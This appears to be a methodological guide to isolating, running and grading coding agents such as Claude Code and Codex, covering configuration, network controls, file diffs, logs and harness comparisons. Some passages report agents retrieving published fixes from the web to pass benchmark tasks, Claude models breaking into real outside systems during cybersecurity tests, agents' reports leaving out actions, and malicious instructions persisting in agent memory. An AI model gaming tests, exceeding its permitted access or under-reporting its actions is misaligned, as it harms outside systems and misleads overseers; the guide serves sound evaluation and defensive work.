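Since 6 November 2026, testers have been able to stop flag fetching without affecting telemetry by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`. That day's release also changed auto mode for runs with flags or telemetry off. If Anthropic's server cannot check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses the action instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. A scripted trial usually has nobody to ask, so Claude Code could refuse more actions than before. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0` restores the built-in classifier.

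### Bare mode and its alternatives

Claude Code's bare mode (`--bare`) does several of these jobs at once by skipping the automatic search for hooks, skills, custom commands, sub-agents, plugins, external tool servers, memory notes and CLAUDE.md files. The model can still run shell commands and read and edit files. The adapter can add instructions, plugins, tool servers and custom agents through separate options. Skills also load from any extra directory the adapter names with `--add-dir`.

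Anthropic recommends bare mode for scripts that need the same result on every machine, but the list of what it skips does not include environment variables, feature flags, updates or settings files as a whole. A tester should still clean the environment and use an empty configuration directory.

Bare mode also never reads a saved subscription login or the system keychain, so the adapter has to provide an API key, a helper program that supplies one, or credentials for a service such as Amazon Bedrock. Testers therefore can't use bare mode to test what a subscriber gets through a Pro or Max login.

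Anthropic plans to make bare mode the default for `claude -p` in a future release, but it was still a separate option on 24 November 2026. When the default changes, an adapter that relies on normal loading will lose its instruction files, plugins and memory unless the tester has pinned an earlier release.

Two other options restrict Claude Code in different ways:

| Option | What loads from the machine | Built-in tools |
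|---|---|---|
| `-p` alone | Everything Claude Code finds | The usual set |
| `-p --bare` | Only the customisations the adapter names | Shell, file reading and file editing |
| `-p --safe-mode` | No customisations, apart from some administrator policies | The usual set |
| `-p --restricted` | Administrator settings and the file passed with `--settings` | No shell or web fetching unless the adapter names them |

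Safe mode is closer to the ordinary product than bare mode is because it keeps the usual tools and login methods. Anthropic intends it for checking whether a customisation has caused a problem. Restricted mode is meant for evaluation software on a shared machine. It removes the shell, but a coding agent usually needs to run tests, so the adapter would have to add the shell back by name.

### Two ways to isolate Claude Code

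Bare mode suited Khatri's July 2026 study of instruction files. Khatri deleted the AGENTS.md file from every workspace and passed its text to Claude Code through an option that extends the system prompt. No other instruction file could load. Codex had no equivalent option, so Khatri put the text at the start of the user's request.

One of the three Claude Code repeats ran on a local machine and the other two in a locked-down container environment. Without the local repeat, the pass rates stayed between 53% and 55% in all three conditions, so the difference in machines does not seem to have affected the main result.

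In their October 2026 study of outdated instructions, Xu and Wu kept normal loading and gave each agent a separate configuration directory with the personal instruction file for that condition. Bare mode, used in the normal way, would have skipped the files they were testing. Normal loading is closer to what users experience, but it gives the tester more to control. For example, any instruction file in a folder above the project would also have loaded.

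### An annotated set of commands

Xu and Wu published the full commands for both agents. They ran Claude Code 2.1.302 with these settings:

| Setting | What it does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| `-p` | Runs one request and exits | Hooks in the project also run |
| `--model sonnet` | Selects Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The alias can change meaning, so a full name is safer |
| `--permission-mode acceptEdits` | Lets the agent edit files without asking | Most shell commands still need permission |
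| `--allowedTools`, with rules for Python and pytest | Lets the agent run code and tests | Claude Code may refuse other commands the agent needs |
| `--disallowedTools`, with rules for pip | Blocks commands that install Python packages | A Python script could still start pip |
| `--strict-mcp-config` | Loads no tool servers, because the command names none | Hooks and skills can still load |
| `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` | Selects the study's own configuration directory | Files can build up if trials share it |
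| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_AUTO_MEMORY=1` | Turns off automatic memory | Instruction files still load |
| `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER=1` | Stops background updates | Manual updates still work |

The settings for Codex 0.163.0 were simpler:

| Setting | What it does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| `codex exec` | Runs one request without interaction | Settings in a trusted project still load |
| `-m gpt-6-sol` | Names the model | OpenAI could change the model behind the name |
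| `-s danger-full-access` | Turns off Codex's sandbox | Commands can change files anywhere the user can and reach the network |
| `CODEX_HOME` | Selects the study's own configuration directory | History and logs can build up if trials share it |
| `PIP_REQUIRE_VIRTUALENV=1` | Makes pip refuse to install packages outside a virtual environment | The agent could create such an environment |

OpenAI advises turning off the sandbox only when something else isolates the agent. The published Codex settings have no switch for memory or updates, so anyone repeating the study should check how the installed version handles both.

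Before starting either agent, Xu and Wu removed every environment variable whose name began with `CLAUDE`, `ANTHROPIC`, `OPENAI`, `CODEX` or one of several cloud-provider prefixes. They also removed eight others by name, including `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` and the variables that change where Python looks for code. The list does not include `DO_NOT_TRACK`, a privacy setting that also stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, so a tester who has it set could follow the published procedure and run a slightly different agent.

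Claude Code could run Python and little else without approval, while Codex could run any command. This difference makes direct comparisons between the agents less reliable, but it does not affect the study's main finding, which comes from comparing each agent with itself.

### Harbor and its adapters

Harbor separates work common to all agents from work specific to one. In Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses, Harbor started one container per trial, restricted the network, ran the agent and scored the result with the benchmark's own tests. Each harness still needed its own settings, even where the researchers wanted the same conditions.

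| Condition | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 300 steps | Turn limit | `step_limit=300` | `build.steps=300` |
| High reasoning effort for GLM-5.3-Flash | Command-line option | Field in each request to the model | Model configuration file |
| Long conversations with the Qwen models | Summarises at about 78,000 tokens | Stops at the model's limit | Summarises at about 78,000 tokens |
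| Working without the internet | Web search turned off | No special step | Search program installed in advance |

The last row shows how isolation can break an agent. OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use. With the network closed, the download fails and two of the agent's search tools stop working. Liu and Han installed the program beforehand so that the test environment would not lower OpenCode's score.

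Chen and colleagues also used Harbor when they ran Claude Code with added memory systems. They gave every trial one processor core, 4GB of memory, 10GB of storage and at most 200 turns. They used Harbor 0.3.0, whereas Liu and Han used 0.22.0. The framework can change between releases just as the agent can, so testers should record its version too.

### Checking that the settings took effect

An adapter can send a setting that has no effect. In Liu and Han's trials with the Qwen models, Claude Code requested extra-high reasoning effort, but the server running those models ignored the request. The researchers confirmed this with a single test prompt to the same server. They also set the window to 110,000 tokens, but found that Claude Code typically began summarising long conversations at about 78,000.

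The adapter can compare Claude Code's start-up record with the declared model, tools and plugins, and stop the trial if anything differs. Tool servers need care because they take time to connect. When the adapter names servers explicitly, recent Claude Code releases wait up to 30 seconds for them by default, so a slower server may not be ready for the agent's first step.

Instruction files are harder to check. One method is to put a harmless instruction, such as a request to end every reply with an unusual word, in a file that should not load. If the word appears, the file has loaded. Its absence is weaker evidence that the file didn't load, because the instruction may have been loaded but not followed.

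### Published answers on the open web

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed in public, so an agent with web access can look up the answer. Liu and Han found agents doing this in early runs, which they later discarded. They searched the agents' tool calls for signs that the agent had retrieved the published fix. DeepSeek and Qwen models had done so in 312 of 439 trials (71%), and they went on to edit a file in all but two of those. Claude models did so in four of 445 trials.

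Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If retrieving the fix caused the whole 25-point gap, it would have raised the overall pass rate by about 18 points. This estimate is rough because agents may have searched more often on some kinds of task than on others. Still, a comparison with open web access could favour models that look up answers.

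Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 93.31% of 344 tasks when it had unrestricted web access and no memory, but 73.16% under their isolation rules. The rules also blocked the project's git history and other copies of its code, so web access may not explain the whole 20-point drop.

A tester can restrict access at three levels, the weakest being an instruction in the prompt. Liu and Han relied on this to keep agents offline until they found the lookups, then switched to network controls.

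Chen and colleagues combined a long set of prompt rules with a hook that inspected each tool call before it ran. The hook blocked search engines, code-hosting sites and most git commands, but let the agent install ordinary packages. They call this environment closed-book rather than fully offline. A filter that looks for known addresses could miss a less common site or an address that a script assembles as it runs. Bare mode would skip such a hook unless the adapter supplied it explicitly.

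The strongest control is an allowlist, which blocks every connection except those the tester has approved. Liu and Han allowed connections only to the model's address and the host machine, which provided a local copy of software packages. They turned off Claude Code's web search separately, since an allowlist does not stop searches that run on the provider's servers. An allowlist may also stop the agent from fetching flags and updating plugins, depending on the addresses used, which would make the agent more consistent but less like the one customers use.

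The agent can also find answers locally. A repository's git history may include the commit that fixed the bug, and a later release of a library contains the fixed code. Khatri deleted the later commits from each repository. Chen and colleagues barred the agent from downloading another version of the project or reading an installed copy.

The problem also arises outside bug fixing. *MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to judge whether proposed additions to a mathematics library were ready for acceptance. The real decisions were public, so the researchers blocked access to the web and git history and started a fresh session for every example.

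### Actions that reach outside systems

Network access also lets an agent affect systems outside the test. A coding agent might push a commit, open a pull request or upload a package while trying to finish its task. Khatri used several overlapping controls to prevent this. The test environment blocked GitHub's address, the adapter removed GitHub access tokens and the repository's links to remote copies, and replacement commands blocked commits and pushes.

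*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been instructed that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

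These tests asked models to attack computer systems, so they do not measure how often an ordinary coding agent would cause harm. They are still a reason why an adapter should check that the network restriction works. Before each trial, it can try to reach an outside address that should be blocked and refuse to start the agent if the connection succeeds. Removing credentials also limits the damage if the restriction later fails.

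### Time limits

A time limit stops a stuck agent from running indefinitely, but it also makes the result depend on the speed of the model's servers. Liu and Han checked this for OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B on their hard tasks. With a 96-minute limit, 12 trials timed out over two runs, and the agent passed 31 of 89. With a ten-hour limit, none timed out and it passed 32, so the shorter limit had made little difference to the score.

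Turn limits are difficult to apply equally because the two products count turns differently. Khatri first sorted tasks by difficulty using turn counts, which wrongly classed eight demanding Codex tasks as trivial. Counting tool calls instead fixed the error. Claude Code can also stop at a spending limit, but it uses its own cost estimate and may exceed the limit.

The tester must also decide in advance how to treat interrupted trials. When a trial ran out of time, Liu and Han scored whatever code the agent had left. Xu and Wu's rules allowed one repeat after a timeout or crash, which could favour an agent that often runs out of time, but they repeated only one of their 320 runs, after a sandbox had rejected a command. If a usage limit or login problem stopped a run, they restarted it from a fresh copy of the project and did not count the interrupted attempt.

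### Stopping the agent and collecting results

How the adapter stops the agent affects what the adapter can collect. If the adapter sends SIGTERM, the standard termination signal, Claude Code exits without recording a result for the unfinished turn. The adapter can end the turn first by sending SIGINT, the signal that Ctrl+C normally produces.

The agent must stop completely before scoring begins. Claude Code ends background shell commands about five seconds after its final answer but waits for background sub-agents, by default for up to ten minutes of idle time. Liu and Han excluded any trial in which the tests started while the agent was still working. In their Claude Opus trials, the network opened during scoring, so an agent still running could have reached the web.

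The adapter should then copy out the event stream, the final message and the project files, so that the tester can compare the files before and after the run. It should keep the agent's original log as well as any converted version. When Liu and Han converted Claude Code's logs to a common format, the conversion added data to every tool result and roughly doubled its size. Anyone who used the converted logs to measure how much text the model had read would have overestimated it.

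Finally, the adapter destroys the container. This matters even when memory is off, because an agent can change its own harness. Claude Code can write extensions called mods during a session, and since 9 November 2026 these turn on without approval in two of its permission modes. Destroying the container removes any mods saved inside it, but pushed commits, usage charged to the account and files written to a folder shared with the host remain.

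## How file comparisons and run records show what happened

Once the adapter has copied out the files and logs, the tester has to work out from them what the agent did, because the agent's own messages are a poor guide. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model 4,799 questions about events during 37 coding tasks. The model scored 52.0% when it had only the user's instructions and the agent's reports, and 92.7% when it had the full record of the session. The second score is unsurprisingly high, since the questions came from that record. The gap was still 34.8 points at the end of 30 tasks that the agent had fixed correctly.

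In one of these tasks, the agent wrote two scripts to test how Django connects to a database. Its report mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not name the scripts or explain what each did. A list of new files would have shown both names, unless the agent had deleted the scripts.

### Comparing files before and after a run

A workspace diff compares the files before and after a run. The tester can produce one, and grade the result, in six steps:

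1. Before the trial, list every file in the chosen folders and save its path, permissions and hash (a checksum of its contents). Keep a copy of the files as well.
2. Run the agent and wait until all its processes have stopped.
3. List and hash the same folders again.
4. Compare the lists. A path that is only in the new list is an addition, and a path that is only in the old list is a deletion. If a path is in both lists but its hash differs, the file has changed.
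5. Pick out the changes that belong to the intended patch, using a rule chosen before the run.
6. Apply the patch to a clean copy of the starting project and run the tests there.

A renamed file appears as a deletion and an addition with the same hash. The hashes do not show what changed inside a file, so the tester needs the saved copy.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses path and content hashes in a system for agents that edit office documents and other project files. The system hashes the files at the start and scans them again after each batch of edits. It shows changes line by line for text and cell by cell for spreadsheets, and the grader receives a list of the files the agent created or modified.

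Scanning during the run can catch changes that a single comparison at the end would miss. If an agent creates a script, runs it and deletes it, the file lists from before and after the trial are identical.

It is safer to scan a coding agent's whole configuration directory and list the expected log files in advance than to leave the directory out. The agent writes session logs there in almost every trial, but excluding the directory to avoid them would also hide new memory notes and changed settings.

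### What Git does not show

Many testers use Git instead, because it already tracks the project's files. But a plain `git diff` shows only unstaged edits to tracked files. If the agent stages its fix for the next commit, or commits it, the command prints nothing. Comparing the files with the saved starting commit solves this, but new files still do not appear until someone adds them to Git. Ignored files, such as local settings and build output, normally stay out of the comparison.

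Suppose an agent has to correct the rounding in a program that calculates invoices. It makes four changes:

- It edits `src/invoice.py` so that the program reads its rounding rule from a settings file.
- It changes the rule from `down` to `half_up` in `config/local.ini`, which Git ignores.
- Its test run leaves a new file, `rates.cache`, which Git neither tracks nor ignores.
- It saves a memory note in the home directory about the rounding rule.

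| Change | `git diff` | `git status --ignored` | Hashes of the project folder | Hashes of the project and home folders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source file | Shows the edit | Lists the file as changed | Detects it | Detects it |
| Ignored settings file | Misses it | Lists the file, but not as changed | Detects it | Detects it |
| New cache | Misses it | Lists the file as untracked | Detects it | Detects it |
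| Memory note | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |

A change to the settings file is the easiest to overlook, because `git status --ignored` lists the file both before and after the run, and Git has no earlier version to compare it with.

File comparisons can miss a pushed commit, a new row in a remote database or a process that is still running, so the tester also needs records from the affected service. *COMEMBENCH* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, saves a digest of the application's state before and after each task that changes it, and keeps a receipt from the clean-up step.

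### Why tests can pass in one copy and fail in another

In the invoice example, the tests pass in the agent's workspace because the settings file there contains `half_up`. The patch contains only the edit to `src/invoice.py`. When the tester applies it to a clean copy, the settings file still contains `down`, so some totals are a cent too low and the tests fail.

Whether this should count as a failure depends on what the user asked for. A developer working alone on that computer would have a working program, but a colleague who downloaded the commit would not. Most coding benchmarks require a patch, so the clean-copy result is the right one to use there. The tester should decide which result counts before the trial.

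A failure in the clean copy can also be the tester's fault. If the agent creates a necessary source file and the tester extracts the patch with a plain `git diff`, the new file is missing from the patch and the tests fail. Running the tests in both copies helps to find such errors:

| Used workspace | Clean copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The patch works without the agent's leftovers |
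| Pass | Fail | The fix needs something outside the patch, or the tester extracted the patch incorrectly |
| Fail | Pass | A leftover cache, setting or process interfered with the tests |
| Fail | Fail | The patch is wrong, or the test environment is broken |

The tester should copy the workspace before running tests in it, because the tests can change files too.

Khatri ran the hidden tests in the workspace each agent had used. This is simpler and keeps any package the agent installed, but a pass does not prove that the patch is complete. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) extracted each patch with `git diff` and graded it later in a separate Docker container. Before any agent ran, Arjmandi checked that each task's reference solution passed its tests and that the unfixed code failed them.

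Keeping the patches also lets researchers grade them again. Arjmandi's first round of grading produced 85 errors because a disk was full. Arjmandi regraded 114 suspect runs from their saved patches, without paying for new agent runs, and the errors disappeared.

### Treating edits as decisions

File changes can also show what an agent decided, so evaluators don't have to rely on its explanation. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark in which someone has updated a Java project's code but not its tests. The agent has to find the tests that need attention.

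Shang and colleagues infer the agent's decisions from its edits. They count a modified or deleted test as one the agent classified as outdated, and an added test as one it classified as missing. They then compare these edits with the developers' own. A change to an existing test matches if the developers changed the same test method. A new test only has to be in the same file as the developers' new test, because the agent can't be expected to choose the same name.

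This method applies the same standard to agents that write very different summaries, but an edit is imperfect evidence of a decision. An agent gets no credit if it spots an outdated test but runs out of time to change it, while one that only reformats a test is counted as having judged it outdated.

Shang and colleagues gave each task its own Git worktree and ran Claude Code 2.1.45, which came out before automatic memory. In current releases, worktrees of the same repository share automatic memory notes, which a comparison of the worktree's files would not reveal. Anyone who repeats the study with a current release should therefore turn memory off or clear it between tasks.

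### Snapshots of an agent's memory

A tester can check whether a trial left a note behind by copying the memory directory before and after the trial and comparing the copies. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses such snapshots to study whether malicious instructions persist in an agent's memory. Only entries that are new or changed in the second snapshot count as evidence that something persisted. The agent's statement that it saved a note does not count, and neither does a successful call to the memory tool, because the memory system may store something different from what the agent sent.

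For each run, the evaluators save a bundle containing the conversation, tool events, memory snapshots, workspace diffs and records from outside services. If a log they need is unavailable, they treat the case as an evaluation error so that no one mistakes the missing log for proof that nothing happened.

The timing of the second snapshot depends on the product. Claude Code writes notes during the session, so a copy taken after it stops should include them. Codex writes its notes hours later, so a conversation may still become a note even if the memory directory is unchanged at the end of the trial.

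A snapshot also cannot show whether the agent read an existing note. To check this, Chen and colleagues look for a successful search or file read that returned the note. They also count a note as read if the harness puts it into the context automatically, as Claude Code does with its memory index.

### Misreading the agent's logs

Accurate log entries can still mislead a tester who compares two products. Turn counts misled Khatri about eight demanding Codex tasks. Codex logged one completed turn per session, which was correct by its definition of a turn, but each task took 18 to 51 tool calls and up to 20 minutes.

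Arjmandi made a more expensive mistake with token counts. Model providers charge less for input their servers have already processed and cached. Anthropic's interface reports cached input separately from other input, while the software library behind deepagents, another harness in the study, included it in the input total. Arjmandi's program added the cached tokens to both input counts, so it counted them twice for deepagents.

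For example, suppose a deepagents session reads 1,000 input tokens, of which 900 come from the cache and 50 are newly written to it. Only the other 50 should be charged at the ordinary input price. The program would add the 950 cached tokens again and record 1,950. To calculate the cost, it would subtract the 900 tokens read from the cache but not the 50 written to it, so it would charge 1,050 tokens at the ordinary price instead of 50. The recorded costs for most deepagents runs were roughly five to eight times too high.

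Arjmandi published a correction in September 2026 and withdrew the earlier cost comparisons. The corrected totals for models on the OpenAI account came within 4% of the money that had left the account. On the Anthropic account, the balance fell by $989, but the usage records accounted for only $701. Fifty-eight runs on that account ended without a usage record.

The runs with missing records were probably not a random sample, because a record was missing only when a run ended before the harness had reported its usage. Leaving them out could make an agent that often crashes look cheaper than it is. Depending on which harness spent the missing $288, deepagents would have cost between 0.7 and 2.3 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own harness, so the records don't show which was cheaper.

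A log can also omit the detail an experiment needs. Arjmandi tested whether cutting tool output at 30,000 bytes would save money. The logs had kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody could tell whether any output had reached the limit.

### A second record outside the harness

Missing entries are harder to notice than misread ones. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record of a run. In 19 of the paper's 28 runs of the research agent SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made. In many of these cases, the model had requested several tools at once. SWE-agent accepts only one at a time, so it rejected the reply and asked for another, without saving the rejected reply or the rejection.

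Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they had kept a separate record. A proxy saved every message between the harness and the model, and other software logged each process and file change. They then compared this record with the harness's own to find events the harness had left out and entries that were suspect because they appeared only in the harness's record.

To test this method, they altered 66 records from runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it also reported calls that SWE-agent itself had dropped. Having a Claude model read the records carefully worked less well. On an earlier set, it flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones.

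Most of the 365 unaltered records from five harnesses were sound, but 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The study did not run Claude Code or Codex, so it does not show how often their logs lose information.

The outside record also has gaps. A proxy may not record the output of a session's last command, because that output may never be sent back to the model. Using a proxy can also change how the product behaves. Claude Code, for example, turns off a tool-search feature by default when its requests go to another host. To check for this, a tester could run the proxy on a sample of trials and compare their results with the rest.

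### A model run manifest

A run manifest is the record of versions, settings and environment kept with each result. Zhao and colleagues give every run a manifest that nobody can change afterwards. It records the versions of the agent and adapter, the model settings, the run limits, the memory policy, the random seed, and hashes of the configuration, environment and grading software.

It also helps to record how the tester knows each value. The manifest below describes the invoice trial. "Verified" means the tester's own software set or measured the value, and "reported" means the value comes from the agent.

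| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Task and starting commit | `invoice-17`, with the full commit ID | Verified |
| Container image | Hash of the image | Verified |
| Adapter and test versions | Commit ID of each | Verified |
| Agent release | Claude Code 2.1.322, with the program file's checksum | Verified |
| Start and end times | From the adapter's clock, in UTC | Verified |
| Model requested | `claude-opus-5-5` | Verified |
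| Model that answered | `claude-opus-5-5`, from `modelUsage` | Reported |
| Reasoning effort requested | High | Verified |
| Reasoning effort the server used | No evidence | Unknown |
| Plugins and tools loaded | Built-in tools only, from the start-up record | Reported |
| Feature flags | Fetching on, values not visible | Unknown |
| Memory before the trial | Empty directory | Verified |
| Memory after the trial | One new note, with a copy | Verified |
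| Other file changes | One source file, one ignored settings file, one new cache | Verified |
| Tokens and cost | From the agent's final usage record | Reported |
| Changes to remote systems | Not checked | Unknown |
| How the agent stopped | Finished, exit code 0 | Verified |
| Test result | Passed in the used workspace, failed in the clean copy | Verified |

A tester who doesn't know a value should write "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank or filling in the expected value. In Arjmandi's records, the field for the container image's hash was "unpinned" in all 891 rows, so readers at least know that they cannot confirm the exact image.

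The status applies only to the stated value. The adapter can verify that it requested high effort, but this doesn't verify that the server used it, since Liu and Han found a server that ignored the effort setting. Some values can be upgraded later. If the total cost of a run matches the provider's bill, the tester can mark the total as verified, though the split between individual trials is still only reported.

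A hash of the finished manifest shows whether anyone has edited it since, but not whether its entries were true. When Dai and colleagues made one harness write false records in 28 runs, its built-in integrity check passed every time.

### Rules for excluding failed trials

Some trials fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, and counting them would make its score too low. But a tester who decides case by case which failures to exclude, after seeing the results, can easily excuse a favourite agent more often than its rival. Zhao and colleagues therefore sort failures into three categories. They count failures of the system under test against it, set aside tasks with a defect in the benchmark, and exclude and rerun trials in which a server or container was unavailable.

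A tester of coding agents could adopt these rules before the first trial:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent finished, but its patch fails | Count a failure |
| The agent reached the time limit | Grade the patch it left and record the timeout separately |
| The agent crashed | Count a failure unless other evidence shows an outside fault |
| The model's server or the container was unavailable | Rerun from a fresh copy, at most twice |
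| The reference solution also fails | Set the task aside for every agent |
| The usage record is missing | Keep the test result and mark the cost as unknown |

Run records need a separate field for timeouts because an agent can produce a correct patch and then fail to stop. In Arjmandi's study, 81 graded runs reached the 20-minute limit, and 22 of them had left a patch that passed.

Reporting the score with and without exclusions shows how much the exclusion rules change it. Suppose 60 of 100 trials pass, 30 fail and ten never produce a result. The pass rate is 67% if the tester drops the ten, but it could have been anywhere from 60% to 70% if all ten had produced results. Arjmandi gave DeepSeek V3.2 a score of 19.7%, which left out two timeouts and seven runs that never reached grading. The score over all 80 planned runs was 17.5%.

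Crashes with no clear cause are the hardest to classify. Thirteen of Arjmandi's runs with Anthropic's harness crashed for unknown reasons on machines with 8 GB of memory, and Arjmandi reran all of them and counted none as failures. If the harness itself had used too much memory, the reruns gave it unfair extra attempts. Logging memory use from outside the container would help the tester tell whether the agent used up its memory allowance or the machine failed.

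## Whether to test the agent stripped down or as shipped

A run manifest can describe any configuration accurately, but testers still have to choose which one to test. They can strip the agent down by removing its memory, plugins and local settings, or test it as shipped, with the defaults that users get. There are good arguments for both, and much of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions about the same product.

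### The argument for stripping

The argument has three premises:

1. A tester can credit a difference in results to an agent only if the other causes of that difference are equal.
2. Memory, plugins and local settings vary from one machine to another and can affect results.
3. Removing them makes the other causes equal.

The first premise is ordinary experimental logic. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, applies it to agents that use different models, where comparing behaviour can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. But a tester can make other causes equal without removing them, for example by giving both agents the same instruction file, or by assigning trials to machines at random so that local settings favour neither agent on average.

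The choice also depends on what the tester means by "the agent". A memory feature is part of what the tester is measuring if the claim is about Claude Code as a product, but it is an outside influence on the results if the claim is about a language model.

The second premise is true, but the size of the effect varies widely. One sentence changed Codex's pass rate by 21 points in Xu and Wu's experiment, while Khatri found no significant effect.

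The third premise is the weakest, because removing the same kind of feature from two products may hurt one more than the other. Arjmandi points out that testers cannot impose identical tools on products from different companies, so two stripped products still differ in their prompts, tools and stopping rules.

### The argument for testing as shipped

The argument against stripping the agent down is that users get the product with its default features on, and those features may be what makes it work, so testing with them on better predicts what users will get.

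Users start with the defaults, but many then add plugins and instructions. The defaults themselves also vary. Claude Code's starting configuration can depend on the operating system, the subscription plan, the model provider and whether this is the first session after installation. Just two possibilities for each would give 16 combinations. Testing the agent as shipped is still meaningful, but this variation is a good reason to declare the configuration and perhaps to test two or three common ones.

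Tests of products as shipped usually still change some settings. Liu and Han aligned step limits, summarising and network access, and left the other settings alone. Arjmandi turned off the vendors' approval and sandbox features because each run already had its own virtual machine.

Some exceptions make a test more realistic. A developer with an unfixed bug can't find the solution in the project's history, because nobody has written it yet. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that some benchmark containers still held later commits, including the reference fixes. They removed those commits and retested eight models on 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, and no model's score rose. Each score came from a single run, so the smallest drop could be chance.

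Testers can measure whether default features make the product work. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a package that shortens old tool results as the context fills and steps in when the agent repeats itself or stalls. The model had a small context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes for each of 169 tasks. It fully solved 43 tasks (25%) without the package and 72 (43%) with it. Arjmandi notes that the package did almost nothing when the window was wide.

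Liu and Han found that removing either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code had little effect. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on 45 hard tasks, though a test that small could miss a loss of several points.

People who favor testing agents as shipped often argue that a stripped agent is a different product. That is a sound objection to claims about the product, but it doesn't apply to claims about the model alone. These results suggest that stripping the agent can make a large or small practical difference, depending on the feature and the conditions.

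### Claude Code on Imaging-101

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write programs that reconstruct images from raw measurements, such as medical scans and telescope data. The researchers ran seven models in the same pipeline so that differences in score would come from the models. This pipeline, which they built themselves, let the agent revise its program up to five times. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 17 of the 57 tasks (29.8%). Claude Code, which the researchers tested separately, passed 32 (56.1%).

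The 26-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap is about 9 to 44 points.

The cause is harder to identify. Claude Code could install any package, debug in a shell and explore files freely, while the agents in the pipeline could not. It also had no five-round limit and worked until it produced a result. The paper's main text doesn't name the Claude Code release or the model behind it, so the model may have differed too.

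Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer working environment, but their design can't separate its effect from those of the other differences. Because the environments were unequal, they present Claude Code's score as a reference point and leave it out of their controlled results.

The 56.1% therefore shows what Claude Code can do on such tasks, but not how much its harness adds. To find that out, a tester would run the same model in both harnesses, with and without free package installation in each.

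### The same model in a native and a neutral harness

Arjmandi came closer to isolating the harness by running each of two models in its vendor's own (native) harness and in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from several vendors. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 80 tasks twice. The tasks were 61 fixes from private repositories and 19 programming-contest problems.

| Model | Tasks | Native | Neutral | Difference in points (95% interval) |
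|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 repository | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 contest | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | All 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 repository | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 contest | 100% | 100% | 0 |

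Neither model shows an overall advantage for its native harness, though the intervals are too wide to prove that the harnesses are equal. With Opus, the overall figure combines two opposite results. If w is the share of contest problems, the expected difference is

−9.0 × (1 − w) + 23.7 × w

This is zero when w is about 0.28. If the pattern is real, the neutral harness would do better for a team with a smaller share of contest-like problems than that, and the native harness would do better for a team with a larger share.

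The pattern needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared in only about 0.3% of shuffles, but Arjmandi chose how to split the tasks after seeing the results. The 80 tasks also over-represent those on which the two native agents had disagreed in an earlier screening, which made up 30% of the final set but 9% of the full collection.

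The harnesses differed more clearly in speed. With Opus, the neutral harness reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs and the native one in only one. Among completed runs, the median time was 596 seconds in the neutral harness and 392 in the native one. A developer waiting for an answer would notice the difference, even though the overall pass rates are almost the same.

Two other studies also found small differences. On 391 easier tasks, Liu and Han measured Claude Opus 5.5 at about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in either alternative, with 90% intervals of roughly 0 to 4 points. Shang and colleagues tested seven combinations of harness and model on finding tests that need updating. All seven scored between 45.7% and 49.4% on accuracy, which counts both missed tests and false alarms.

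### A poor adapter can hide what an agent can do

The adapter has the largest effect. Zheng and colleagues connected OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to 350 GitHub issues in two ways, using the model GLM 5.1 both times.

The minimal adapter put OpenClaw in the task's container, gave it the issue and asked it to type out a patch in its final reply. The full adapter prepared the workspace, had the agent edit the project's files, and exported the patch from the repository without stray files. The revised version of the paper, which averages three runs, reports pass rates of 19.3% with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. Liu and Han cite similar figures from the first version, 19.1% and 73.4%.

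Most of the gap comes from the answer format. A patch has to reproduce line numbers and surrounding text accurately, and a small error can stop it from applying. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of patches failed to apply, compared with less than 1.5% with the full adapter. If those rates cover all 350 tasks, about 62% of the patches that applied solved the task with the minimal adapter, compared with about 72% with the full one. The tasks whose patches applied may have been easier than average.

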